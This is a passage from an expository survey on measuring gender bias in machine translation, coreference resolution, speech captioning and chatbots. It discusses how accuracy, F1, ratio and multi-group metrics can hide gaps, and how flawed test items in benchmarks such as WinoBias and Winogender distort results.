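The opposite pattern is also common. One Polish system in the study by Kocmi and colleagues had a male–female gap of 50.3 points and a stereotype gap of only 4.3. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (Saunders and Byrne, 2020) explains how this happens. A system that translates nearly everyone as male gets nearly all the men right and nearly all the women wrong. Because men make up half of both the stereotypical cases and the others, accuracy is about 50 percent on each, and the stereotype gap is close to zero. Saunders and Byrne therefore also report the ratio of masculine to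 feminine translations, which should be near 1, and treat the stereotype gap as less meaningful when the ratio is very high or very low.

de Vassimon Manela, Errington and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotype and Skew*, found the same pattern in language models that fill in a missing word. They hid the pronoun in WinoBias type 2 sentences and checked whether the model preferred "he" or "she". DistilBERT, a small model, had an average stereotype gap of 1.3 points and an average male–female gap of 61.2. Its F1 was 64.9 and 67.2 for "he" on the two halves of the data, but 4.8 and 5.0 for "she". A model that always answered "he" would score 66.7 and 0, so DistilBERT was close to doing just that. RoBERTa, which used "she" more often, had a male–female gap of only 9.2 but a stereotype gap of 32.8. (In this version of the task neither pronoun is actually wrong, so the scores describe the model's preferences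 and not its mistakes.)

As translation systems improve, their male–female gap tends to shrink while their stereotype gap grows. Lee, Koh and colleagues (2023), in *Target-Agnostic Gender-Aware Contrastive Learning for Mitigating Bias in Multilingual Machine Translation*, compared seven versions of three translation models, averaging results over ten languages. Translation quality had a correlation of −0.97 with the male–female gap and 0.91 with the stereotype gap. SMaLL-100, the weakest of the three main models, had a male–female gap of 31.4 points and a stereotype gap of 9.9, while NLLB-200, the strongest, had gaps of 9.4 and 24.9. This is probably because systems that start using feminine forms use them first for nurses and secretaries. Seven related models are a small sample, but Kocmi and colleagues found correlations in the same directions among the competition systems, although the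 one for the stereotype gap was weak.

### Translation results from 2025 and 2026

In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) used WinoMT to test three related language models on translation from English into Italian. Llama 2 is a general-purpose model from 2023. TowerBase is Llama 2 after more training on text in several languages, including translations. TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning, which is training on example requests and good responses, here mainly for translation tasks. The gaps in this table are differences between the accuracies they report. They took the results for mBART, an older model built for translation, from their earlier work.

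| Accuracy | Men | Women | Male–female gap | Stereotypical | Counter-stereotypical | Stereotype gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 80.8% | 23.3% | 57.5 points | 64.8% | 40.1% | 24.7 points |
| TowerBase | 78.4% | 22.6% | 55.8 points | 65.2% | 36.6% | 28.6 points |
| TowerInstruct | 72.9% | 52.0% | 20.9 points | 75.9% | 49.7% | 26.2 points |
| mBART | 83.2% | 46.5% | 36.7 points | 76.6% | 54.0% | 22.6 points |

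Between Llama 2 and TowerInstruct, the male–female gap fell by almost two thirds while the stereotype gap hardly changed, so a tester who calculated only the stereotype gap would miss the effect of the extra training. Accuracy on women rose from 9.9 to 40.9 percent in stereotypically male occupations and from 39.5 to 65.4 percent in stereotypically female ones. Accuracy on men fell in both groups, so the male–female gap shrank partly because TowerInstruct made more mistakes about men.

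TowerInstruct's overall accuracy, 58.6 percent, is lower than the average of its scores on men and women because WinoMT also includes the 240 "they" sentences. The overall figures match what the models would get if all of these sentences counted as wrong in Italian. Under that scoring, a model that made no mistakes about men or women would score only 93.8 percent.

Manna and colleagues add two other measures. The first is the share of minimal pairs in which the model translates both the "he" version and the "she" version correctly. A model that relies on a stereotype gets only one sentence of each pair right, so it scores zero. Llama 2 scored 13.1 percent and TowerInstruct 36.7 percent. The second is a prediction gap, for which the researchers changed the pronouns to "they" and counted masculine and feminine translations. Llama 2 used the masculine 85.3 percent of the time and TowerInstruct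 75.2 percent.

Kappl tested translation out of German, using 288 sentences adapted from WinoMT. German already marks gender on the noun, so a system doesn't have to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Google Translate still translated "die Managerin", a female manager, as the masculine Spanish "el gerente". Its Spanish translations were 66.8 percent accurate, with a male–female gap of 11.9 points and a stereotype gap of 15.6. GPT-4o-mini, the only general-purpose language model in the study, was the most accurate of the six systems in all seven target languages, with 95.8 percent in Spanish but only 55.4 percent in Russian. In Spanish, its male–female gap was 1.7 points and its stereotype gap was −0.8.

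Xu and Mendes (2026), in *Gender Bias Evaluation in English-Portuguese Automated Translation Outputs*, checked translations of 120 WinoMT sentences by hand. All four systems (Google Translate, DeepL, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3) had trouble keeping the right gender and produced mostly masculine forms. The bias was stronger in the two dedicated translation systems. All 120 sentences go against a stereotype, so one can calculate a male–female gap from them but not a stereotype gap.

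In *Can Explicit Gender Information Improve Zero-Shot Machine Translation?*, Tran, Vu and colleagues (2025) asked a version of Llama 3.3 to identify the gender of a person in WinoBias sentences, and it was right 99.34 percent of the time. Adding the inferred gender to translation requests for five other models usually raised an automatic quality score. Language models may therefore be able to work out the gender when asked but fail to use it when they translate. The evidence is indirect, because different models did the two tasks and the quality score does not measure gender specifically.

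WinoMT's sentences are artificial. *MT-GenEval* (2022) instead uses naturally occurring English sentences, along with gender-swapped versions, to test translation into eight languages. A translation counts as correct if it contains no words that belong only to the other gender's version. Lee and colleagues object that this rule would accept a translation that leaves out the relevant words, so they also require words of the right gender to appear. For NLLB-200, the stricter rule lowered accuracy from 66.4 to 57.1 percent, but it affected both genders about equally, so the male–female gap stayed almost the same, at 16.8 and 16.7 points.

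### What accuracy, F1 and the true positive rate leave out

WinoMT's sentences about women all have the same gold label, female, so accuracy on them equals the true positive rate for "female". F1 also depends on precision, so a gap in F1 can look much smaller than a gap in accuracy.

Suppose a translation system assigns the correct gender to 80 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and the wrong gender to the rest. The accuracy gap is 40 points. The system produces 140 masculine forms, 80 of them correct, and 60 feminine forms, 40 of them correct. Its F1 is 66.7 for men and 50 for women, a gap of 16.7 points. The F1 gap is smaller because translating women as men lowers the system's precision for men, which lowers the F1 for men.

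The same effect probably explains why Lee and colleagues report different values for two measures that should be identical on WinoMT. They define one as the difference in accuracy between male and female sentences, and the other as the difference in true positive rate. For SMaLL-100, they report 31.4 points for the first and 57.5 for the second. The 31.4 is most likely the F1 gap that WinoMT's software calculates.

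Sentences with "they" can reverse the sign of an F1 gap. *Improving Gender Translation Accuracy with Filtered Self-Training* (Choubey, Currey and colleagues, 2021) describes two imaginary models that are both 80 percent accurate on men and on women. Model A translates every "they" as masculine, and model B translates half of them as masculine and half as feminine. With 100 men, 100 women and 20 people referred to as "they", model B has an F1 gap of zero. Model A has a gap of −7.3 points, which looks like a bias in favor of women, although its only bias is that it defaults to the masculine.

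Choubey and colleagues propose using the difference in true positive rate instead, which leaves out the "they" sentences. This removes the misleading minus sign, but the new gap is zero for both models, so it does not reveal model A's masculine default either. A tester needs to count masculine and feminine outputs to detect that default.

Microsoft Translator's 0.0 for German is also an F1 gap, and the published figures leave open the possibility of a large difference in true positive rate. Suppose the system had translated 1,637 of the 1,826 men and 1,244 of the 1,822 women correctly, and had translated all 240 "they" sentences as masculine. Its accuracy would be 74.1 percent and its F1 gap 0.0, as published, but its true positive rates would be 89.7 percent for men and 68.3 percent for women, a gap of 21 points.

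In pronoun resolution, as the surgeon example showed, accuracy can hide opposite gaps in two kinds of error, and the true positive rate ignores false positives. On WinoMT, accuracy also counts a translation as wrong when the scoring software can't identify its gender. This happened in about 13 percent of the Russian translations that Kocmi and colleagues tested. These cases were almost equally common for men and women, so they lowered accuracy much more than they changed the gap.

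### Differences and ratios

A tester who has a score for men and a score for women can compare them in several ways. If a system is right about 90 percent of men and 80 percent of women, the difference is 10 points. The gap looks modest as a ratio of the scores, which is 80/90, or 0.89. It looks larger as a ratio of the error rates, because the system is wrong about 20 percent of women and 10 percent of men, which makes the error rate for women twice as high.

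| Right about men | Right about women | Difference | Ratio of scores | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 10 points | 0.89 | 2.0 |
| 99% | 98% | 1 point | 0.99 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 10% | 10 points | 0.50 | 1.1 |

If a system improves from the first row to the second, the difference falls from 10 extra errors for every 100 women to 1. The ratio of errors does not change, so a woman is still twice as likely as a man to encounter an error. The third row has the same difference as the first, but the system is right about women half as often as about men.

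The measures can also rank real results in opposite orders. In the Italian test, mBART was right about 92.2 percent of men and 61.0 percent of women on stereotypical sentences, and about 71.9 and 35.9 percent on counter-stereotypical ones. The gap is worse on the counter-stereotypical sentences when measured as a difference (36.0 points against 31.2) or as a ratio of scores (0.50 against 0.66). But the ratio of errors is worse on the stereotypical sentences (5.0 against 2.3), because the system made so few mistakes about men in stereotypically male jobs.

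The difference between scores suits estimates of how many extra mistakes a system will make about women. The ratio of errors is more informative when errors are rare, since a small difference can then mean twice as many errors. This ratio works less well with F1, because 100 minus F1 is not the share of cases that a system gets wrong. The ratio of scores, which the GAP corpus uses, moves toward 1 as both scores approach 100 percent, even if the system still makes several times as many errors about women as about men. Readers can calculate all three if a paper reports both original scores.

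### Opposite gaps in an average

Microsoft's male–female gap of zero came from averaging two gaps of about 30 points in opposite directions. They cancelled because WinoMT has about as many sentences about male occupations as about female ones. If three quarters of the sentences had been about male occupations, the same system's gap would have been 0.75 × 30.2 − 0.25 × 30.2 = 15.1 points. The gap therefore depends on the mix of occupations in the test, and it would be different for users who write mostly about engineers and drivers.

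Stereotype gaps can also cancel out when averaged. GPT-4o-mini's gaps in Kappl's seven languages range from −15.5 points in Russian to +5.4 in Hebrew and average −0.7, while their absolute values average 4.7. The negative gap in Russian means that the model did better on counter-stereotypical cases, by about 19 sentences out of 121.

Dropping the signs before averaging prevents gaps in opposite directions from cancelling, and de Vassimon Manela and colleagues do this in both of their measures. But it also prevents chance differences from cancelling. If a test had 40 separate sentences about men and 40 about women for each occupation, a system that was right 80 percent of the time regardless of gender would still show an average absolute gap of about 7 points per occupation. Absolute values also lose the direction of a gap. After all three of Zhao and colleagues' changes, the neural system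 scored 81.3 on stereotypical type 2 sentences and 83.4 on the others, but their table lists the difference as 2.1, which hides that the stereotypical sentences no longer had the higher score.

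## Deciding whose gender is compared and in which categories

The gaps calculated so far all compare referents, the people a text mentions. Language systems also serve the people who speak or write to them, and a system may treat men and women equally in one role but not in another. A tester therefore has to decide whose gender to compare, what to accept as evidence of it, and how many categories to use.

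### Referents, speakers and users

Suppose 100 men and 100 women test a dictation program by each reading out one sentence about a man and one about a woman. In this invented example, the program makes more mistakes with women's voices, whether the sentence is about a man or a woman.

| Sentences transcribed without a mistake | About a man | About a woman | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male speakers | 90% | 90% | 90% |
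| Female speakers | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Average | 82.5% | 82.5% | |

The gap between speakers is 15 points and the gap between referents is zero. A program that often wrote "he" for "she", whoever was speaking, would have a gap between referents but none between speakers.

The user is the person who asks the system to do something. In dictation the user is also the speaker, but with video captions the two are usually different people. If the captions are worse for female speakers, a deaf man who watches a woman's video gets worse captions.

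### Gaps between speakers

*Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions* (Tatman, 2017) compared eight men and eight women from each of five English-speaking regions. All 80 had posted videos of themselves reading a list of words whose pronunciation varies by region, such as "caramel" and "route". Tatman checked the captions by hand and calculated each speaker's word error rate, which is the number of words the software got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words spoken.

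*Dialect and Gender Bias in YouTube's Spanish Captioning System* (Jimenez and Kern, 2026) lists the study's average rates. A positive difference means the captions were worse for women.

| Word error rate | Women | Men | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 38% | 30% | 8 points |
| Georgia | 56% | 37% | 19 points |
| New England | 49% | 37% | 12 points |
| New Zealand | 60% | 27% | 33 points |
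| Scotland | 52% | 55% | −3 points |
| All speakers | 51% | 37% | 14 points |

The overall gap was 14 points, but it varied widely by region. Among speakers from New Zealand, the error rate for women was more than twice the rate for men, while among speakers from Scotland it was slightly lower for women than for men. With eight people in each group, one or two unclear recordings could move a regional average by several points. The error rates are high partly because the speakers read single words, which gave the software no sentence context.

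Women's voices are higher on average, so Tatman checked whether pitch was the cause. She recorded one woman reading the list and made six altered copies, three higher and three lower. YouTube made only 9 mistakes in 434 words, and pitch had no significant effect. With so few mistakes, though, an effect would have been hard to see.

A follow-up the same year, *Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy of Bing Speech* (Tatman and Kasten, 2017), tested YouTube's captions and Microsoft's Bing Speech on four American dialects. It found no reliable difference in accuracy between men and women for either system. YouTube's error rates did differ by dialect and race, and were lowest for white speakers and for speakers of General American. The follow-up had no speakers from New Zealand, where the first study found its widest gender gap.

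More recent systems don't consistently favor men either. *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's SeamlessM4T on recordings in 19 languages. Both models recognized women's speech better on average in two of the three collections of recordings, and the favored gender varied by language. Differences in pitch, speaking rate and vocabulary did not explain the gaps. In one collection, Whisper's error rate was above 20 percent for half of the men's Arabic recordings and 40 percent of the women's. For the Dutch recordings, the two shares were equal.

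A gap between speakers needs to be measured separately in each language, and preferably in each dialect. In Jimenez and Kern's Spanish recordings, YouTube's error rate was lowest for Puerto Rican women, at 16 percent, and highest for Argentinian speakers, at 24 percent.

### Gaps between users

A chatbot usually doesn't know its user's gender, but it can respond to ways of writing that are more common among women or among men. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) had GPT-4 write two versions of each of 427 real requests for help with emails, job applications and resignation letters. One version had more hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), words like "we" and "our", and adjectives like "lovely", all of which linguists have found to be more common among women. The other version was more direct and used "I" and "my".

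They sent both versions to four language models and compared the replies. Requests with features more common among women generally got plainer, less formal text, most clearly for emails and job applications. The replies did not differ significantly in politeness, although the requests differed a great deal. Human judges found that the rewriting had kept the task the same in 57 of 60 sampled pairs, but they rated the rewritten requests somewhat less realistic than real ones.

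Van Koevering and Field then added an instruction to sign off with a common male or female name. The name had virtually no effect. A tester who varied only the names would have concluded that the system treated male and female users alike.

The experiment compares two ways of writing rather than women with men. A man who hedges gets the same reply as a woman who hedges. Suppose the features lower a formality score by 10 points, and 30 percent of women's requests and 20 percent of men's contain them. The average score for women is then (0.30 − 0.20) × 10 = 1 point lower than for men. The result is also a prediction gap, because there is no gold label for how formal an email should be.

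*Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (Janzen, Eroglu and colleagues, 2026) compared actual users instead. The researchers asked 59 people, most of them professional programmers, to complete programming tasks with an AI model of their choice and to state their own gender. Women's and men's programs passed automatic tests about equally often. But when other AI models reviewed the programs, they approved 70.6 percent of the women's submissions and 62.9 percent of the men's. The difference ranged from 2.7 percentage points for Anthropic's models to 16.4 for the Llama models run by Groq. Because the more than 1,000 reviews covered the work of only 59 programmers, the habits of a few people could account for some of the difference.

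### Words, identities and names

Speakers and users can state their own gender, as they did in the programming study. A tester usually has to infer a referent's gender from words alone. Cao and Daumé III (2019) argue in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* that researchers treat several different things as one because all of them are called "gender".

Grammatical gender is a class of nouns that affects the form of other words in the sentence. The Spanish noun "persona" is feminine even when it refers to a man. English is usually said to have no such classes, but it has words whose meaning includes a gender, such as "mother" and "Mrs." Cao and Daumé III call this lexical gender. A pronoun can also present a particular person as male or female, which they call referential gender. Social gender concerns roles and expectations. People who hear "My cousin is a librarian" may picture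 a woman, although neither noun is gendered.

Gender identity is a person's own sense of their gender, and it can't be determined from a pronoun alone. Some men who perform in drag are "she" on stage and "he" at home, and a non-binary person (someone who is neither simply a man nor simply a woman) may use "she", "they" or another pronoun. The male–female gap on Winogender is therefore, strictly speaking, a gap between "he" and "she".

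First names are weaker evidence of gender than pronouns. "Jean" is usually a man's name in French and a woman's in English, and many languages have few names that indicate gender. A tester who sorts people by name will therefore misclassify some of them. Random mistakes shrink the measured gap, as they would with WinoMT's automatic labels. If the two groups are the same size and a share e of people is misclassified at random, the measured gap is 1 − 2e times the true gap.

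Using only names that clearly indicate gender reduces these mistakes, but Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2022), in *Theories of "Gender" in NLP Bias Research*, warn that it can skew the sample toward the cultural majority. Sorting by name also classes every non-binary person as either a woman or a man. These problems matter less when the tester is studying names themselves, as in the experiment with sign-off names, because the result then describes only how a system responds to names.

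### Removing clues to gender

Cao and Daumé III built a test called MAP (Maybe Ambiguous Pronoun) to find out which clues people and systems use. Each item is a passage from Wikipedia with a pronoun and two names, and the task is to choose the person the pronoun refers to. The researchers could hide four kinds of clue:

- They replaced "he" and "she" with "they" or with a neopronoun, a newer gender-neutral pronoun such as "xey" or "ze".
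- They replaced full names with an initial and a random surname.
- They replaced gendered nouns with neutral ones, such as "sister" with "sibling".
- They deleted titles such as "Mrs."

They hid each of the four clues in turn. They also hid all four and restored each one separately. Crowdworkers and five coreference systems then resolved the references in each version.

The crowdworkers' accuracy fell most when the pronouns were made gender-neutral. Names were the next most useful clue. Hiding gendered nouns or titles made no significant difference, although titles appeared in only 3 percent of the passages. Once the pronoun was neutral, hiding the other three clues had almost no further effect, presumably because there was no longer a "he" or "she" to match them with. The systems showed much the same pattern at lower accuracy.

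Cao and Daumé III conclude that people and systems rely heavily on gender, and especially on stereotypes. The reliance on gender is well supported, but the reliance on stereotypes is less certain. The two people in a MAP passage may be a woman and a man, in which case "she" identifies the right person without any stereotype. Readers may also make more mistakes with "xey" simply because they have rarely seen it.

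### Texts about trans and non-binary people

Their other test, GICoref, uses 95 real documents with a much wider range of pronouns. The documents come from Wikipedia articles about non-binary people, LGBTQ periodicals, and fan fiction used with the writers' permission. Of the pronouns, 35 percent are "they", 27 percent "he", 20 percent "she" and 18 percent neopronouns. Some people in the texts change their name or pronoun partway through, so a tester could not assign them to a single category.

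The best of the five systems had an F1 score of 34.3 percent. Stanford's neural system scored 34.2 percent, compared with about 60 percent on a standard test. The low scores don't show how much of the difficulty comes from gender, since fan fiction is also unlike the text that such systems usually train on.

A simpler and more informative measurement is how often a system recognizes a pronoun as a word that refers to someone, which it must do before it can link the pronoun to a person. All five systems recognized at least 95 percent of the "he" and "she" pronouns. On average, the systems recognized about 90 percent of "they" but only 13 percent of neopronouns, and two systems never recognized a neopronoun. A test with only "he" and "she" would have missed this failure.

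### How researchers define gender

Such tests were rare when Cao and Daumé III examined about 150 papers on language technology that mention gender. Among the papers on coreference, 18 dealt with people's social gender, and 17 of those assumed it has only two categories. Only one of the 18 distinguished social gender from the gender of words.

Devinney and colleagues later surveyed 176 papers specifically about gender bias. They collected 126 in 2020 and sampled another 50 from those published in 2020 and 2021.

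| | First 126 papers | Later 50 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Considered only men and women | 118 (94%) | 41 (82%) |
| Did not clearly define gender | 62 (49%) | 24 (48%) |
| Compared correctness for women and men | 51 (40%) | 21 (42%) |

Papers most often measured bias by comparing correctness for women and men. About a fifth of the earlier papers and a third of the later ones acknowledged that gender is not binary, often with a sentence in a footnote or limitations section, but still used a binary method. Nine of the later papers included more genders in their account of the subject, but more than half of these had trouble including them in practice, for instance because they had little data about non-binary people.

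The pattern seems to have continued. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) describes most work on gender bias as comparing performance for cisgender women and men, with research on everyone else treated separately as an LGBTQ topic. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) cites studies from 2023 to 2025 in which language models handled gender-neutral pronouns poorly and did worse on non-binary categories.

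### A gap of zero with four pronouns

A system can show no gap between two groups and still fail badly for people outside them. In this invented test, three systems each answer the same 100 sentences in four versions, which use "he", "she", "they" and "xe".

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He" | 90% | 80% | 40% |
| "She" | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| "They" | 60% | 65% | 40% |
| "Xe" | 20% | 45% | 40% |
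| Male–female gap | 0 | 10 points | 0 |
| Largest gap | 70 points | 35 points | 0 |
| Worst group | 20% | 45% | 40% |
| Variance | 825 | 162.5 | 0 |

System A is unbiased and system B is biased when measured by the male–female gap, but system A is wrong about "xe" four times out of five. Its overall accuracy on ordinary text would also hide these errors. If 98 percent of the pronouns were "he" or "she", 1.5 percent "they" and 0.5 percent "xe", system A would be right 89.2 percent of the time.

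In *Some Myths About Bias*, Calado criticizes the assumption behind such measures that the relation between genders is ideally symmetrical. Calado mainly criticizes methods that use word vectors, but the same assumption can mislead when bias is measured as a performance gap, because making "he" and "she" equal does not help people who use neither pronoun.

With more than two groups, a tester needs a different summary. One option is the largest gap, which is the best group's score minus the worst group's. It is easy to understand, but it leaves out the groups in between, and system C gets a perfect result by being equally bad for all groups. The worst group's score avoids the second problem and puts system B first. But it doesn't show how much better the other groups fare, so a system that scored 45 percent for every group would tie with system B.

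Variance is the average squared distance of the groups' scores from their mean, so it takes every group into account. But it can improve when a system gets worse. If system A's accuracy on "she" fell from 90 to 60 percent, its variance would fall from 825 to about 619, although accuracy would not have risen for any group. The largest gap would stay at 70 points. Only the male–female gap would reflect the decline, widening to 30 points.

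A tester can also apply the worst-group idea to individual sentence templates. Gautam and colleagues count a template as correct only if a model gets it right with all four pronouns. The largest version of FLAN-T5 had an F1 of 88.8 on their test but got only 43.9 percent of the templates right by this stricter rule.

All these summaries depend on how the tester draws the categories. Merging "they" and "xe" into one group called "other" would raise system A's worst score from 20 to 40 percent and reduce its largest gap from 70 to 50 points. Adding small groups also tends to widen the largest gap by chance alone. The safest practice is to publish the summary alongside every group's score and number of cases.

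### Reasons to compare only two groups

The best argument for comparing only men and women is that a tester may have too little data on anyone else. Attanasio and colleagues also compared men with speakers who had chosen "Other" as their gender, but could do so in only five languages. They had 86 recordings from these speakers in Spanish and 8 in Catalan. On the English recordings, SeamlessM4T's error rate was 38.7 percent higher for "Other" speakers than for men, while Whisper's was the same for both. They call this analysis exploratory. Janzen and colleagues had one non-binary and one transgender participant, and left both out of their analysis. Two people are too few for a reliable average, but leaving them out means the study has no evidence about users like them.

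Some of the statistics that these measurements rely on, such as the US labor figures WinoBias uses to define its stereotypes, also have only two gender categories. Van Koevering and Field focused on features associated with women and men because few linguists have measured how people of other genders write.

Researchers also keep two gender categories for continuity. Devinney and colleagues quote some who wanted their work to be compatible with existing datasets. A tester who wants to know whether a 2026 system is less biased than a 2018 one has to calculate the same gap for both. Devinney and colleagues object that each paper that follows earlier ones for this reason makes the binary harder to challenge.

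These reasons apply much more to speakers and users than to referents. Finding 100 non-binary speakers of Catalan is difficult, but anyone who has written 100 test sentences with "he" and "she" can add versions with "they" and "xe". Some sentences will need rewording for "they", as in Winogender. But measuring accuracy on "xe" requires no labor statistics, and researchers who add it can still compare the male–female gap with earlier results.

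## Writing test sentences and checking them

A tester who writes the sentences controls their pronouns, occupations and right answers. But small mistakes in the sentences can distort the result, and even a harmless rewording can change the size of the gap.

### Building a minimal pair

The first step is to choose two people the pronoun could refer to. Winogender pairs each occupation with a participant whose role should have no typical gender. WinoBias pairs two occupations with opposite stereotypes, so the stereotype favors one person and counts against the other. This probably makes WinoBias the harder test, but a wrong answer does not show which occupation caused it.

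The next step is to write two endings that settle whom the pronoun refers to. In this invented example, "she" is the plumber in the first sentence and the tenant in the second:

- The plumber called the tenant because she had finished the repair.
- The plumber called the tenant because she had reported a leak.

The sentences differ only in their endings, as in Winogender's paramedic sentences. The tester then changes only "she" to "he", which produces two minimal pairs. The sentences also work with "they" because their verbs begin with "had" and not "was".

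Ambiguous pronouns are easy to miss at this stage. WinoPron, a revised test by Gautam and colleagues, gives the example of an advisor and a student who meet to discuss "their" future, where "their" could refer to one of them or both. In a sentence about a doctor and a patient, "his diagnosis" could be the one the doctor made or the one the patient received.

The order of the two people matters too. Suppose a system is always right about "he" but always links "she" to the nearer person. In the sentences above, it would link "he" to the plumber half the time but would never link "she" to the plumber, which looks like a stereotype about plumbers. The tester can correct this by adding sentences that mention the tenant first, such as "The tenant paid the plumber after she had finished the repair" and "The tenant paid the plumber after she had received the bill." Across all four sentences, the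 system links each pronoun to the plumber half the time, so the apparent stereotype disappears. The male–female gap in accuracy is still 50 points, because the system is wrong in half of the sentences with "she".

Finally, people who did not write the test sentences should answer them. For WinoPron, a program first checked that the two sentences in each template pair were identical up to the pronoun and contained no other pronouns. An outside annotator then judged that every sentence was grammatical and that 98.2 percent had a single, correct answer. Rudinger and colleagues list human validation as one difference between Winogender and WinoBias.

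### What the design controls and what it costs

The two sentences in a minimal pair differ only in gender. They have the same topic, length and vocabulary, so none of these can explain why a system answers them differently.

Sentences built from templates give the tester precise control but lack the variety of natural language, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*. A model could also get them right without working out what they mean, for example by linking "repair" to "plumber" because the two words often occur together. Gautam and colleagues did not control for such shortcuts in WinoPron and say that its scores are therefore generous. They also advise caution with models trained on data from after August 2024, because published sentences can end up in a model's training data.

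A second drawback is that the sentences cover few roles. Winogender has 60 occupations and WinoBias has 40, and a different selection could give a different result. Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) examined this in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, using another test with 164 occupations, in which a model judges whether "The man bought a bagel" follows from "The doctor bought a bagel." They drew 100 random samples of a tenth of the occupations and found that the scores of three models overlapped, so which model looked least biased could depend on the sample. Larger samples gave steadier scores.

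Using US job statistics to define stereotypes creates another problem, because the statistics may not match what people expect or who does the job in other countries. Under the majority rule that Zhao and colleagues used, supervisors (44 percent women) count as stereotypically male and accountants (61 percent women) as stereotypically female. *SweWinogender 2.0*, a Swedish test inspired by Winogender, includes figures from Statistics Sweden instead. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (Kumar, Flint and colleagues, 2026) used people's ratings of how female each role seems. Ratings also cover roles that are not jobs, such as "customer", and earlier research had found that models' biases follow social stereotypes more closely than labor statistics.

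### An audit of four tests

*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) is the most detailed audit of such sentences, covering Winogender, WinoBias and two tests for language models, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. The StereoSet item that gave the paper its title was supposed to measure a stereotype about race but began with a sentence about liking Norwegian salmon.

The researchers asked what each test was supposed to measure and whether its sentences measured it. Four of them first read items independently and merged their notes into a list of flaws. They then used the list to label 100 random items from each dataset, or all 120 templates for Winogender.

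The list has 22 kinds of flaw in individual items. Some mainly affect the other two tests, such as using a first name to stand for a race. These examples come from the two pronoun tests:

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Grammar mistake | A cleaner "wrote to the manager and ask him for advice" (WinoBias) |
| Missing word | A tailor gives a farmer a sweater "and asked to put it on", without "him" (WinoBias) |
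| Wrong or ambiguous gold label | "The supervisor berated the accountant for his poor behavior", with the supervisor as the right answer (WinoBias) |
| A second stereotype | A laborer persuades a clerk to give up because "he" or "she" was stronger (WinoBias) |
| A supposedly neutral person with a gender association | "Homeowner" (Winogender) |

The audit also criticizes each test as a whole. The tests' creators offer little analysis of which stereotypes the items cover, and the scoring weights every item equally, no matter how harmful or trivial the stereotype is.

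| Share of items | No flaws | No flaws, or only basic errors |
|---|---|---|
| WinoBias type 1 (needs world knowledge) | 22% | 28% |
| WinoBias type 2 (grammar also helps) | 38% | 48% |
| Winogender | 58% | 59% |

By this count, flaws affected 78 percent of type 1 items, 62 percent of type 2 items and 42 percent of Winogender templates. Correcting basic errors, such as bad grammar, missing words and wrong labels, would not help much, because most of the flawed items have other kinds of flaws, either instead or as well.

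These percentages depend heavily on who judges the sentences. An editor experienced in annotation labeled the same samples and recorded only seven flaws in Winogender's 120 templates, so at most 6 percent were affected. The editor found more in WinoBias, mostly unnatural wording (28 cases), grammar mistakes (12) and implausible situations (10), but only one wrong or ambiguous label. Blodgett and colleagues consider the editor's counts a lower bound, because whether a person notices a flaw depends on how obvious it is. Both counts suggest that WinoBias has more flaws than Winogender, but the exact share of flawed items in each is uncertain.

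### How a wrong label changes the score

The sentence about the supervisor shows how a faulty item can affect a test. People usually berate someone for that person's own behavior, so "his" should refer to the accountant, but the label is wrong. Suppose the version with "her" has the same label. The table compares a system that interprets the sentence correctly with one that relies only on job statistics.

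| | Answer for "his" | Answer for "her" | Score with the wrong label | Score with the right label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the sentence | Accountant | Accountant | Both wrong | Both right |
| Follows the stereotype | Supervisor | Accountant | Only "his" right | Only "her" right |

With the wrong label, a system that follows the stereotype scores higher than one that interprets the sentence correctly. The label also reverses the item's effect on the male–female gap, because the stereotype-following system gets credit only for the man when it should get credit only for the woman.

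The stereotype gap is the same whichever person is labelled as the right answer. If it is the supervisor, the stereotypical version uses "his", and if it is the accountant, it uses "her". In both cases the second system is right on the stereotypical version and wrong on the other, while the first system scores the same on both. The gap stays the same whenever the test contains both versions and the system always chooses one of the two people. Wrong labels of this kind can therefore distort accuracy and the male–female gap more than the stereotype gap, which WinoBias was designed to measure.

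Ambiguous sentences can affect the stereotype gap because the stereotype is the only cue they give a system. Suppose a system is always right when the sentence is clear and follows the stereotype when it is not. If 20 of 100 pairs are ambiguous, the system will score 100 percent on the stereotypical versions and 80 percent on the others, and the entire 20-point gap will come from sentences that have no right answer.

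### Repairing Winogender

Gautam and colleagues found spelling mistakes in Winogender, as well as paired sentences whose wording differed before the pronoun. In one pair, the first sentence has a counselor disclose to a patient that "she" has to report certain issues, and the second has the patient disclose to the counselor that "she" has a history of substance abuse. "She" refers to the first person mentioned in both, so a system that always chooses the first person gets both right. In the new version, both sentences begin "The counselor told the patient that she". One ends with the counselor's professional duty to report, and the other with the patient not having to pay for the sessions.

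Winogender uses the grammatical forms of pronouns unevenly. Of its 120 templates, 89 have a subject form ("he", "she"), 27 a possessive ("his", "her") and only 4 an object form ("him", "her"). WinoPron has 120 templates for each form and adds "xe" to the pronouns, for a total of 1,440 sentences.

All nine systems tested scored lower on WinoPron, by an average of 10 F1 points. The table shows four of them. LingMess and CAW-coref are dedicated coreference systems, SpanBERT-large is a language model further trained on coreference, and FLAN-T5-xxl is a general-purpose language model. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

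| F1 | Winogender, all pronouns | WinoPron, all pronouns | WinoPron, "he" forms | WinoPron, "she" forms | Male–female gap on WinoPron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingMess | 85.5 | 64.4 | 79.2 | 76.3 | 2.9 |
| CAW-coref | 81.3 | 67.3 | 79.6 | 76.6 | 3.0 |
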